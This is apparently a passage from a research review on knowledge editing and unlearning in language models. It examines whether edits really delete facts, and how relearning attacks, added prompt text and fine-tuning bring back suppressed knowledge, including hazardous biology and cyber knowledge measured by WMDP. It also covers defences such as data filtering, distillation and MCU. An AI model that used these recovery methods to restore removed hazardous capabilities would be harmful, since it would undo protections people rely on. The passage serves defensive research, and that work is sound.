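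The tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. Their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and near zero at most other layers. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success by itself, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. They varied the goal too, which could be to insert a false answer, erase a fact, strengthen it, or make the model give the right answer when the subject was noised, as in causal tracing. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. Much of the variance was still unexplained, but tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percent.

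This refutes the idea that tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it, but not causal tracing as a description of the forward pass. Tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing a fact and editing it are different problems. Similarly, patching in Asiaee's experiments did not show where to train. The results are also consistent with the conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact. They cover two models, the larger with 6 billion parameters, and only facts that fit a short sentence.

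ROME could insert a new answer at layers where tracing found little sign of the old one, so those edits are very unlikely to have worked by overwriting the old fact in place. Hase and colleagues suggest that the edit overrides what the other layers contribute, but they leave that explanation to later work.

### One mask for many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether different edits depend on the same weights. They edited Counterfact facts in three models and trained a *mask*, a grid of zeros and ones in which each zero deletes the weight at that position in the edited matrix. For ROME, they trained one mask to work for 3,000 separately edited copies of a model, each with a different false fact. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts together and trained the mask on one of the edited layers.

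The researchers trained the mask to make the old answer more probable than the new one by a set margin, to delete few weights, and to keep the model's outputs close to those of the unedited model. They then applied the mask to 1,700 new ROME edits and 1,000 new MEMIT edits, which covered the same ten relations as in training. Before masking, the edited models preferred the old answer in 0 to 7 percent of cases.

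| Method and model | Weights deleted in the layer | Old answer preferred, new edits | Same top token as unedited model, new edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The models still worked with the masks applied. ROME edits had raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. With MEMIT, the mask did some harm, raising perplexity in Llama from 10.8 to 12.5.

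To see how the edits worked, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each block added to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the ROME-edited layer contributed 35 times as much to the new answer as it had to the old one before editing. Attention blocks in later layers added far more than usual, while later MLP blocks changed little. In Llama, the edited layer changed less, but attention contributions jumped at layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these jumps in both models. The researchers conclude that the edit succeeds through *overattention*, in which later layers attend too strongly to the edited signal, suppressing the old fact without erasing it.

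The measurements are evidence that a strong signal passes through attention, but they don't quite establish that the attention is excessive. An attention head's output depends on how much weight it gives a token and on what it copies from that token. If the edited layer writes a signal 35 times larger, attention blocks can contribute more even if their heads' attention weights don't change. Holmov and colleagues cite separate work that found unusually high attention scores on edited subjects, so both effects may be present.

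When they also kept the mask active while ROME was making its edits, the success rate dropped from 98 to 38 percent. More than a third of the edits still succeeded, so their claim that this proves the masked weights are necessary is too strong. Some of the drop may also occur because ROME's formula gives exactly v\* only if every weight in the matrix is in use. Testing a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop is specific to these weights.

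### What a trained mask can prove

The mask was trained on examples that included the old answers, so it might have supplied those answers itself. The edited matrix in GPT-2 XL has about 10 million weights, and the choice of which tenth to delete can carry nearly 5 million bits. Encoding the answers to all 3,000 training facts, which share 236 different answers, takes only about 24,000 bits. Reversing edits from the training set is therefore almost no evidence that the model had kept the facts.

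The new edits are much better evidence because a mask that wasn't trained on a subject can't hold the answer for it, so information specific to that subject must come from the rest of the network. The mask could still have learned something more general, such as a preference for answers that are often true of the ten relations. Holmov and colleagues therefore tried 1,000 ROME edits with ten other relations. The old answer beat the new one in 77 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL and 59 percent in Llama.

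These percentages should be compared with about 50 percent, which is how often the old answer would beat the new one if the mask destroyed the edit, the model knew nothing about the fact, and neither answer was more likely in general. So 77 percent is good evidence that the knowledge survived, but 59 percent is weak evidence. Matching the original top token is a stricter test of whether the model's behaviour came back, but that token may not be the true answer. Before editing, the true answers had an average probability of only 4.5 percent in GPT-2 XL and about 0.0025 percent in Llama, so in Llama they can hardly ever have been the top prediction. Applying the mask to edits of facts that the model never knew would be a useful control.

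It is also not entirely clear what the mask removes. Deleting a weight removes its original value along with the edit's change to it, so the masked model differs from both the edited model and the original. Only 18 percent of the deleted weights were among those ROME had changed most. A simpler method, deleting the 30 percent of weights that the edit had changed most, reversed over 90 percent of edits in GPT-2 XL and Llama. This method needs no training on old answers but requires the original weights for comparison.

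The held-out results make it likely that much of the old information survives, at least in GPT-2 XL. They don't show where, but it could be in the layers that ROME didn't change or in the edited matrix, which is the sum of the old weights and the update. Holmov and colleagues also argue that suppression explains why edits often fail to carry over to related facts. For example, a model edited to give Lyon as the capital of France doesn't adjust its other answers to match. But a true replacement confined to one layer and one subject could fail in the same way.

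### Old answers that return in context

Some prompts make an edited model return to its old answer without any further change to the weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit *superficial* if the model gives the new answer to the plain question but returns to the old one when certain text is added to the prompt. In the paper's example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as president goes back to Joe Biden when the prompt first asks whether Biden is the president. The added text was either a question of this kind, the old answer repeated several times, or a Wikipedia summary about the old answer. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer on the paper's set of Counterfact prompts.

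| Editing method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| PMET | 70% | 67% | 39% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

These figures don't measure how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had already brought back the old answer in a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or an older method, MEND. The added text also points to the old answer, so the model could be copying it. By Greenblatt and colleagues' standard for a reasonable prompt, this is closer to giving the model the information than to asking it to use what it already knows. Adding text about a different wrong answer would show how much of the effect is copying.

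Xie and colleagues also found that, at the last token of the subject, the added text weakened the new answer in the models' early layers, but the old answer still ranked below it there. The old answer entered later, when particular attention heads wrote it to the end of the prompt. Switching off these heads in the ROME-edited Llama lowered the old answer's probability from 57 to 36 percent and raised the new answer's from 16 to 21 percent.

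This is consistent with Holmov and colleagues' finding that late attention carries the new answer, if attention passes on whatever information is at earlier positions. With a plain question, the strongest signal comes from the edited subject. With the added text, the old answer has a second source, which may be the prompt, the model's remaining knowledge, or both. The experiments show that the edit doesn't block every route to the old answer, but they are weak evidence that the model still stores it.

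### When fine-tuning wears an edit away

*On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) found that the old fact usually did not reappear when an edit wore off, as one might expect it to if the edit had only covered it up. Wen and Zhang made 50 separate ROME edits to facts that GPT-2 XL could recall, then fine-tuned the edited models on web text without passages containing relevant keywords. The probability of the new answer started above 99 percent and fell quickly. The probability of other answers of the same type rose, while the original answer stayed unlikely.

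In one case, the model had correctly completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft", with 26 percent probability, ahead of Nokia at 20 percent. ROME changed the answer to Apple, at 99 percent. After two passes through the fine-tuning data, the leading answers were Intel at 25 percent, Nokia at 15 percent and Google at 8 percent.

Fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to explain the loss of the original answers. After editing, the models still recalled about 80 percent of a separate set of 100 unedited facts, and that share barely changed during fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing the previous knowledge.

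An example with invented scores shows how this can fit with the mask results. Suppose the model chooses the answer with the highest total score, and ROME edits one layer's contribution to the scores.

| | Microsoft | Nokia | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other layers | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Edited layer before the edit | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total before the edit | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Edited layer after the edit | 0 | 0 | 6 |
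| Total after the edit | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Edited layer after fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total after fine-tuning | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The edit replaces the layer's old contribution with a strong push for Apple. Fine-tuning weakens that push, but nothing in the training restores the 2 points for Microsoft, so Nokia scores highest. The other layers still add more to Microsoft's score than to Apple's, and recovering some of the old matrix's contribution could make Microsoft the top answer again. "Replaced" then describes the edited layer fairly well, and "suppressed" describes what happens to the information elsewhere. The example doesn't prove that real edits work this way, but it shows that a model can give an answer that is neither the original nor the edited one without the original fact having been erased.

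*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gives mixed evidence on whether the original answer returns when fine-tuning removes an edit. It compared 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The paper reports that models often moved to a third answer, neither the original nor the edited one, but it supports this with individual cases and gives no count. One model originally answered that Laurent Cars worked in Paris, was edited to say Philadelphia, and answered London after fine-tuning. Another, edited to place an Indian television programme in Poland, went back to India.

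An edit on Counterfact succeeds if the new answer is more probable than the old one, so the success rate also shows roughly how often the old answer is still more probable. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-2 7B, fine-tuning with LoRA cut the success rate from 87 to 38 percent. The old answer was therefore more probable in about 62 percent of cases, up from about 13 percent before fine-tuning. In the unedited model, the old answer was more probable for 80 percent of a smaller set of 100 facts, so fine-tuning only partly restored the old preferences. This comparison ignores third answers, which may have been more probable than both.

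Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned selected layers of Llama-2 after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits. All the edits worked at first, but success fell to 91 percent when they trained every layer, 58 percent when they trained only the edited layers, and 60 percent when they trained only the others. In the last case, many edits failed even though the edited weights had not changed. An edit evidently depends on how the rest of the network produces its key and reads its value, as the override account would predict. Wen and Zhang found less of this effect. Single ROME edits in GPT-2 XL survived best when the fine-tuned layers were far from the edited one. The two studies differ in model, editing method and number of edits, so it is unclear which difference matters.

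### Newer editing methods

AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that shouldn't alter the layer's output for existing knowledge. This addresses damage to facts nobody meant to edit, but it doesn't make the new fact more secure. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Llama-3 returned to the old answer more often after edits with AlphaEdit and PMET than with ROME and MEMIT for two of the three kinds of added text. This is more striking because the researchers had selected prompts on which the older methods failed. But the difference isn't general. In Qwen2.5-7B, ROME and AlphaEdit were about level on the Wikipedia summaries, at 56 and 54 percent.

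AlphaEdit's edits were also more fragile than MEMIT's under fine-tuning. With 100 edits to Llama-2 on a question-answering dataset, LoRA fine-tuning lowered MEMIT's success rate from 86 to 76 percent and AlphaEdit's from 93 to 58 percent. Cheng and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning can freely change the directions AlphaEdit uses because existing knowledge hardly depends on them.

Other editors train a second network to predict the weight change. Edits by one of these, MALMEN, lasted about as well as ordinary facts in three of Wen and Zhang's four kinds of fine-tuning, and less well in the fourth, where the fine-tuning data consisted of facts in the same format as the edits. But an edit can last because it suppresses the old answer more firmly, so durability doesn't show that the old fact is gone. Holmov and colleagues have not yet tried their mask on AlphaEdit or on editors that train a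 second network.

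## Does unlearning delete knowledge?

Researchers can test a knowledge edit by checking whether the model gives the new answer. Unlearning doesn't replace the old answer with a new one, so researchers first have to decide what would count as really forgetting it.

### Two standards for forgetting

The strict standard compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the data. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, define the goal as

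pᵤ = the p that minimises D(p, p\*)

Here p\* gives the output probabilities of a model retrained from scratch without the forget data, p ranges over the outputs a method can produce, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The weaker standard requires only that the model behave as if it had forgotten the data, even if it still encodes it. Ren and colleagues suggest that a legal request to delete personal data may require removal, while suppression may be enough to stop a model from giving out harmful knowledge.

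Even the strict formula is about outputs. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, apply the requirement to the weights instead. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. Formally,

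I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process, and I is mutual information, which is zero when neither quantity tells us anything about the other. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess from everything else the model knows.

Many facts can be deduced from others. A model that has lost one family relationship, for example, may be able to work it out from those it still has, so removing one such fact can mean removing more than ten. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested four methods on four models with 55 target facts. No method removed 80 percent of the facts that had to be removed while keeping 80 percent accuracy on the rest.

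A model can produce almost the same outputs as one that never learned a capability and still have that capability latent in its weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean, and an "oracle" with the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities in both languages until almost no difference remained. When they retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. The same thing happened with multiplication and division.

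### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It minimises

loss = E[log π(y|x)], averaged over the forget set

which makes the forgotten text y less and less probable. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss can always fall further, and training can ruin the model. *Gradient difference* counters this by adding the ordinary training loss on the retain set, multiplied by a weight λ.

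Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps only the half of the DPO loss that deals with rejected answers:

loss = −(2/β) E[log σ(−β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)))]

Differentiating this loss gives the gradient-ascent update for each example multiplied by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ), where r is the ratio π/π₀. This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the text becomes improbable, so NPO's updates become weaker than those of gradient ascent.

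These losses specify outputs and leave training to find a mechanism. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets an internal variable instead:

loss = E[Σ‖h(t) − cu‖²] on the forget set + α E[Σ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²] on the retain set

Here h(t) is the activation for token t at a chosen layer, h₀(t) is the original model's activation, u is a fixed random direction, c sets its length, and α weights the second term. Training moves the layer's output on forget text towards the same meaningless vector, regardless of the text's content, while keeping its output on other text close to the original. This resembles a hard intervention that applies to only one subject. The later layers may still work normally if they receive a sensible input.

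*Representational Inertia* (2026) supports that account with scores on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. The original model scored 65 percent and the RMU model 30 percent. Putting a single original layer back into the RMU model raised its score to as much as 63 percent. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, lowered the score only to 46 percent, and its effect was spread across more layers. Restoring the best single layer raised the score to 55 percent, and restoring the best group of four raised it to 62 percent.

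An original layer may bring back knowledge that the unlearned model had lost, so these swaps can't prove that the knowledge was still there. But *Representational Inertia* also reports recovering part of the lost accuracy using only the unlearned model's own activations. The amount recovered depended on the method, and random changes of the same size had no effect. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a stronger case in which changing activations alone brought a model back to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning.

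### Which parts of the network unlearning changes

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) looked for the changes responsible for apparent forgetting. Unlearning could change the output vectors of MLP neurons, where many researchers think facts are stored. It could also change the activations that select those vectors, or the attention blocks that carry information to the end of the text.

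They applied DPO and gradient difference to Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, using ten well-known concepts per model and text from the original training data or a replica of it. They then restored one kind of component at a time, in five consecutive layers, and measured

recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

where the error is the squared difference from the original model's output scores. Restoring the output vectors gave a recovery below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring attention outputs in later layers gave more than 0.3, and restoring the MLP activations in the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more. With attention and MLP activations restored together, recovery peaked above 0.9.

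The figure of 0.001 is weaker evidence than it seems, because restoring the output vectors alone might also have achieved nothing if unlearning had damaged both the vectors and the activations that select them. The combined result is more informative because it used the unlearned model's own output vectors, which evidently still worked when the right activations selected them. But activations copied from the original model's last layers are close to its final answer, so they may supply much of the answer themselves. The experiment shows that unlearning left the output vectors usable, but it doesn't show that the unlearned model could still select the right ones by itself.

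### Retraining on some facts and testing others

In a relearning test, retraining may simply teach the model the answers. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger divided each set of facts into five parts of 157 questions and applied unlearning to all five. They then retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. The facts were meant to be independent, so retraining could undo a general suppression of answers but should not teach the model the answers to the fifth part.

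Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The researchers set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5 percent. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every unlearning method. The test sets covered the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and hazardous knowledge. Retraining still recovered most of the forgotten years when the researchers made RMU so strong that accuracy on retained material dropped to 25 percent, so weak unlearning doesn't explain the result.

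The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60 percent on four-choice questions. A model that knows nothing would score 25 percent by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of 53 percent, or about 79 percent of the original's advantage over guessing.

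Retraining could also teach a model to exploit the test format. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio. Deeb and Roger used a filtered version of WMDP, which may share some of this flaw. Their results on years are less vulnerable to it, since every answer is a year and length can't be used to pick the correct one.

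Deeb and Roger checked for independence most directly with randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent on the test birthdays after retraining on the others. For models that had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was again high after RMU, but below 35 percent after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, little better than guessing. So unlearning sometimes seems to remove facts, or at least hide them from this test. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuned facts are easier to remove because fine-tuning changes the model only superficially. If they are right, tests that first teach a model invented facts will make unlearning look more effective than it is.

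They also built a case where the knowledge was certainly still present. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. They had the model retain some birthdays to keep it from suppressing all of them. Accuracy on the birthdays targeted for unlearning fell to 35 percent, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83 percent. The test can still miss hidden knowledge if a method hides each fact in a different way, because recovering one fact would then not help recover the others.

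### Comparing with a model that never knew

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, included the most important control for relearning tests, a model that had never seen the forgotten data. They used TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B. Extraction strength measures, from 0 to 1, how readily a model reproduces the forgotten text. Utility, measured before any retraining, summarises how well each model performed on what it was supposed to keep.

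| Model | Before retraining | After retraining on retained data | After retraining on retained and forgotten data | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the forget data | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 | 0.199 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Pruning | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 | 0.494 |

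The first column of retraining results is the most informative. The retained data contained none of the forgotten facts, but retraining on it raised extraction strength in every unlearned model, nearly quadrupling it for RMU. It stayed level in the control. The effect was much smaller in the 3-billion-parameter version, where RMU's extraction strength rose from 0.054 to 0.123, but retraining on both kinds of data still raised it to 0.755.

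Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use the same kind of control without any retraining. They copy activations from the unlearned model into the original and measure how far the forgotten answer's log-probability drops. Then they do the same with a model that never saw the data:

share erased at a layer = drop with the unlearned model's activations / drop with the never-trained model's activations

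If the unlearned model still encodes the fact, the original model can recover it from the copied activations, so the drop is small. A weighted average of the drops across layers gives a score from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased). A 1-billion-parameter model trained without half of the forget data scored 0.496, close to the expected 0.5. The score distinguished models trained on the data from models that weren't 97 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for ROUGE, a common measure of text overlap. But the method requires a model retrained without the data, which developers almost never have for knowledge from pretraining.

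### Changing where a fact is looked up

If unlearning mostly changes how a model expresses a fact, changing the components that look it up might work better. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, using facts about which sport an athlete plays, in two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B. They trained probes to read the sport from each layer's activations, and took the MLP blocks where the probes' accuracy rose sharply to be the ones looking it up. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

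Counterfact's answers are too varied for such probes, so they first found the components that directly affect the answer's score, then the MLP blocks that affect the score through those components.

The main experiments replaced facts instead of only removing them. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the lookup blocks to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport, and compared this with fine-tuning the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing. They then retrained each model on the true sports of half of the athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered about 20 percent of the forgotten facts after lookup edits and up to 63 percent after edits guided by causal tracing. Probes could decode the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly after some of the tracing-based edits, and least often after lookup edits.

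This qualifies the finding by Hase and colleagues that tracing a fact doesn't show where to edit it. They mostly measured whether an edit succeeded, whereas Guo and colleagues measured whether it lasted, and used a different way of locating facts. But the relearning evidence comes from only one of their tasks. In another, the models had to forget every athlete in one sport, so knowing the answer for half of the athletes was enough to infer it for the rest. On Counterfact, retraining recovered nothing whichever weights the researchers had edited. There were only three sports, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. A recovery of 20 percent is below that, which may partly mean that the models kept giving the new answer, and they could do so without having lost the old one.

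### Changes that are harder to reverse

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why knowledge returns so easily. They recorded the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget text and found the directions in which these varied most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones. For each direction vₖ they calculated

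recoveryₖ = ⟨hᵤ − hᵣ, vₖ⟩ / ⟨hᵤ − h₀, vₖ⟩

where h₀ is the activation before unlearning, hᵤ after unlearning, and hᵣ after retraining. A value of 1 means that retraining fully reversed the change. Unlearning had mostly changed the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90 percent of those changes. It reversed much less of the change in the minor directions. The pattern was similar for all the unlearning losses they tried.

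Their theory predicts this. After T steps of retraining,

recoveryₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance along direction k and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time retraining has reversed 90 percent of the change in the first, it has reversed about 2 percent in the second. Different examples push the model the same way along the directions they share, and their effects tend to cancel along the others. The derivation treats training as approximately linear and assumes that the retraining text varies in the same main directions as the forget text.

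Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the average activation and the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss, so training has to change the minor ones. They call this minor component unlearning (MCU). The table shows accuracy on two WMDP tests before and after retraining on a separate set of forgotten facts, as in Deeb and Roger's design. The basic method, MLP Breaking, pushes MLP outputs on forget text away from their original direction. CIR, an earlier technique by Sondej and Yang, removes dominant directions from the training gradients instead of from the loss.

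| Method | Cyber, before → after retraining | Bio, before → after retraining | MMLU (cyber / bio model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 61.8% / 58.7% |
| With MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 60.4% / 60.3% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 65.0% / 64.8% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 64.7% / 64.5% |

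MCU achieves little alone, and most of the improvement comes from CIR. But CIR also avoids the dominant directions, so its success still supports the explanation. A control experiment supports it too. When Xiao and colleagues added MCU to CIR but removed random directions instead of dominant ones, accuracy on the cyber test after retraining was 37.6 percent, no better than with CIR alone.

The paper emphasises the gap between accuracy before and after retraining. Adding MCU to CIR reduced this gap from 17.0 to 5.7 points on the cyber test, but half of that reduction came from higher accuracy before retraining, so accuracy after retraining is a better guide. The results also depend a good deal on the details of the method. On the biology test, leaving the average activation in place raised accuracy after retraining to 35.4 percent, which is worse than not using MCU at all.

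Even so, 26.4 percent is close to guessing, and the model lost less than a point on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This is some of the best evidence that unlearning can make knowledge from pretraining hard to recover. But a failed relearning test can't prove that the knowledge was deleted, and the experiments had no control model that lacked the knowledge from the start. Xiao and colleagues also leave resistance to jailbreak prompts to later work.

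The pruning method in the earlier table, by Chen and colleagues, deletes weights whose inputs are much more active on forget text than on retained text. The gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, so retraining on retained data can hardly change a weight whose input is close to zero on that data. This protection against relearning weakens if the retraining data include forgotten material. In Qwen2.5-14B, a stronger version of the pruning lowered accuracy on the WMDP cyber test from 58.3 to 42.9 percent, and retraining on retained data did not restore it. However, the pruning also lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8 to 66.8 percent.

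Damage of this kind can also be mistaken for resistance to retraining, because a collapsed model will recover little. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) therefore measures changes on both general text and forget text. In its tests on Llama-3.1-8B, RMU and a variant regained 27 and 30 percentage points after modest retraining.

Another explanation for easy reversal is that unlearning leaves a model in a narrow valley of the loss, where a small change to the weights is enough to undo it. Sharpness-aware training is meant to reach a wider valley by minimising the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights. Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, used it to train image-captioning models not to mention objects that weren't there. After retraining on 140 examples, the share of LLaVA's captions with such an error rose only from 34.4 to 34.6 percent.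 With an ordinary unlearning method, it rose from 41.8 to 48.9 percent, almost its original level. The advantage was smaller in a second model. These errors are closer to bad habits than to stored facts, and Xiao and colleagues found that sharpness-aware training helped only inconsistently when the target was knowledge.

Better scores on ordinary tests of forgetting don't guarantee better resistance to retraining. An AI judge gave the method in *BLADE* (2026) almost perfect forgetting scores on TOFU, but retraining the model on the forget set for one pass still weakened the forgetting. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted retraining better than gradient ascent and NPO did, but not as well as a model retrained from scratch.

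### Distilling into a new model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce another's output probabilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues used it because their bilingual model had matched the oracle's outputs but kept its old weights. When they trained a student with random starting weights to match the same outputs, it learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The student had received only the outputs, so it had no old Korean mechanism to recover.

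The oracle is not available in practice, so they applied ordinary unlearning first and distilled the resulting model into a student. Distillation slowed relearning after gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible. In some cases the student was nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the initial unlearning had gone badly. RMU had left the arithmetic model with only 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8 percent on multiplication and division, and the student was correspondingly less resistant.

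Training a new model is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

θ(start) = (1 − α)θ(unlearned) + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α determines how much of the old model to discard. Raising α made relearning slower, but the model then needed more training to repair it. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent as much compute. It also required labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

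Those figures come from small models and artificial tasks. On WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed relearning but lowered MMLU scores by almost 5 percent on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers think they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining used. Developers who already distil their models to make them cheaper to run could add unlearning beforehand at little extra cost.

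### Filtering the pretraining data

The most direct way to meet the strict standard is to keep the model from learning the knowledge at all. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The stronger filter removed every document flagged by a list of keywords, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute, and the researchers saw no overall loss of ability outside biology.

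The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, while safeguards added after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. To rule out guessing, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it before fine-tuning.

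Filtering doesn't always make relearning slow, though. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model soon caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical articles. But a model can improve at this by picking up the articles' vocabulary and style, without learning the facts that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

The larger drawback of filtering is that developers have to choose what to exclude before training, so they can't use it on an existing model. It is also unclear whether much larger models could infer the missing knowledge from the remaining data. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on false documents about biological threats, but this added no clear benefit over filtering alone.

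Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using such passages, so the two methods complement each other. But none of the defences the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

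## What else changes when weights are changed?

An edit or an unlearning run can make the intended change to a model and also cause other changes, some of them desirable. If a developer changes the team a model gives for Lionel Messi, its answer about which league he plays in should also change, but its answer about who his mother is should not.

A causal graph distinguishes an edit's side effects from its consequences. Tian and Pearl proved that changing one mechanism can alter only its own variable and those that depend on it. Changes in outputs that depend on the targeted variable are therefore consequences, and an edit that fails to produce them is incomplete. A change in any other output is a *side effect*.

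The graph has to describe facts or behaviours rather than the network, because almost everything a model writes passes through the edited layer and so depends on the edited weights. Developers have to decide which answers should follow from the new fact, and some cases are debatable. For example, a footballer who changes teams may or may not move to another country.

### Comparing texts with the same random noise

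One way to look for side effects is to compare what a model writes before and after an edit. But models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so two texts from the same unedited model will differ too. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, solve this by separating the model's computation from the randomness:

next token = the token w with the highest ℓ(w) + U(w)

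Here ℓ(w) is the model's score for token w, and U(w) is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. The model outputs the token with the highest total, and with Gumbel noise each token is chosen with exactly its probability under the model. Suppose "Paris" scores 5 and "Rome" scores 2, with noise of 0.2 for Paris and 1.1 for Rome. The totals are 5.2 and 3.1, so the model outputs "Paris". If an edit changes the scores to 4 and 6, the same noise gives totals of 4.2 and 7.1, and the edited model outputs "Rome".

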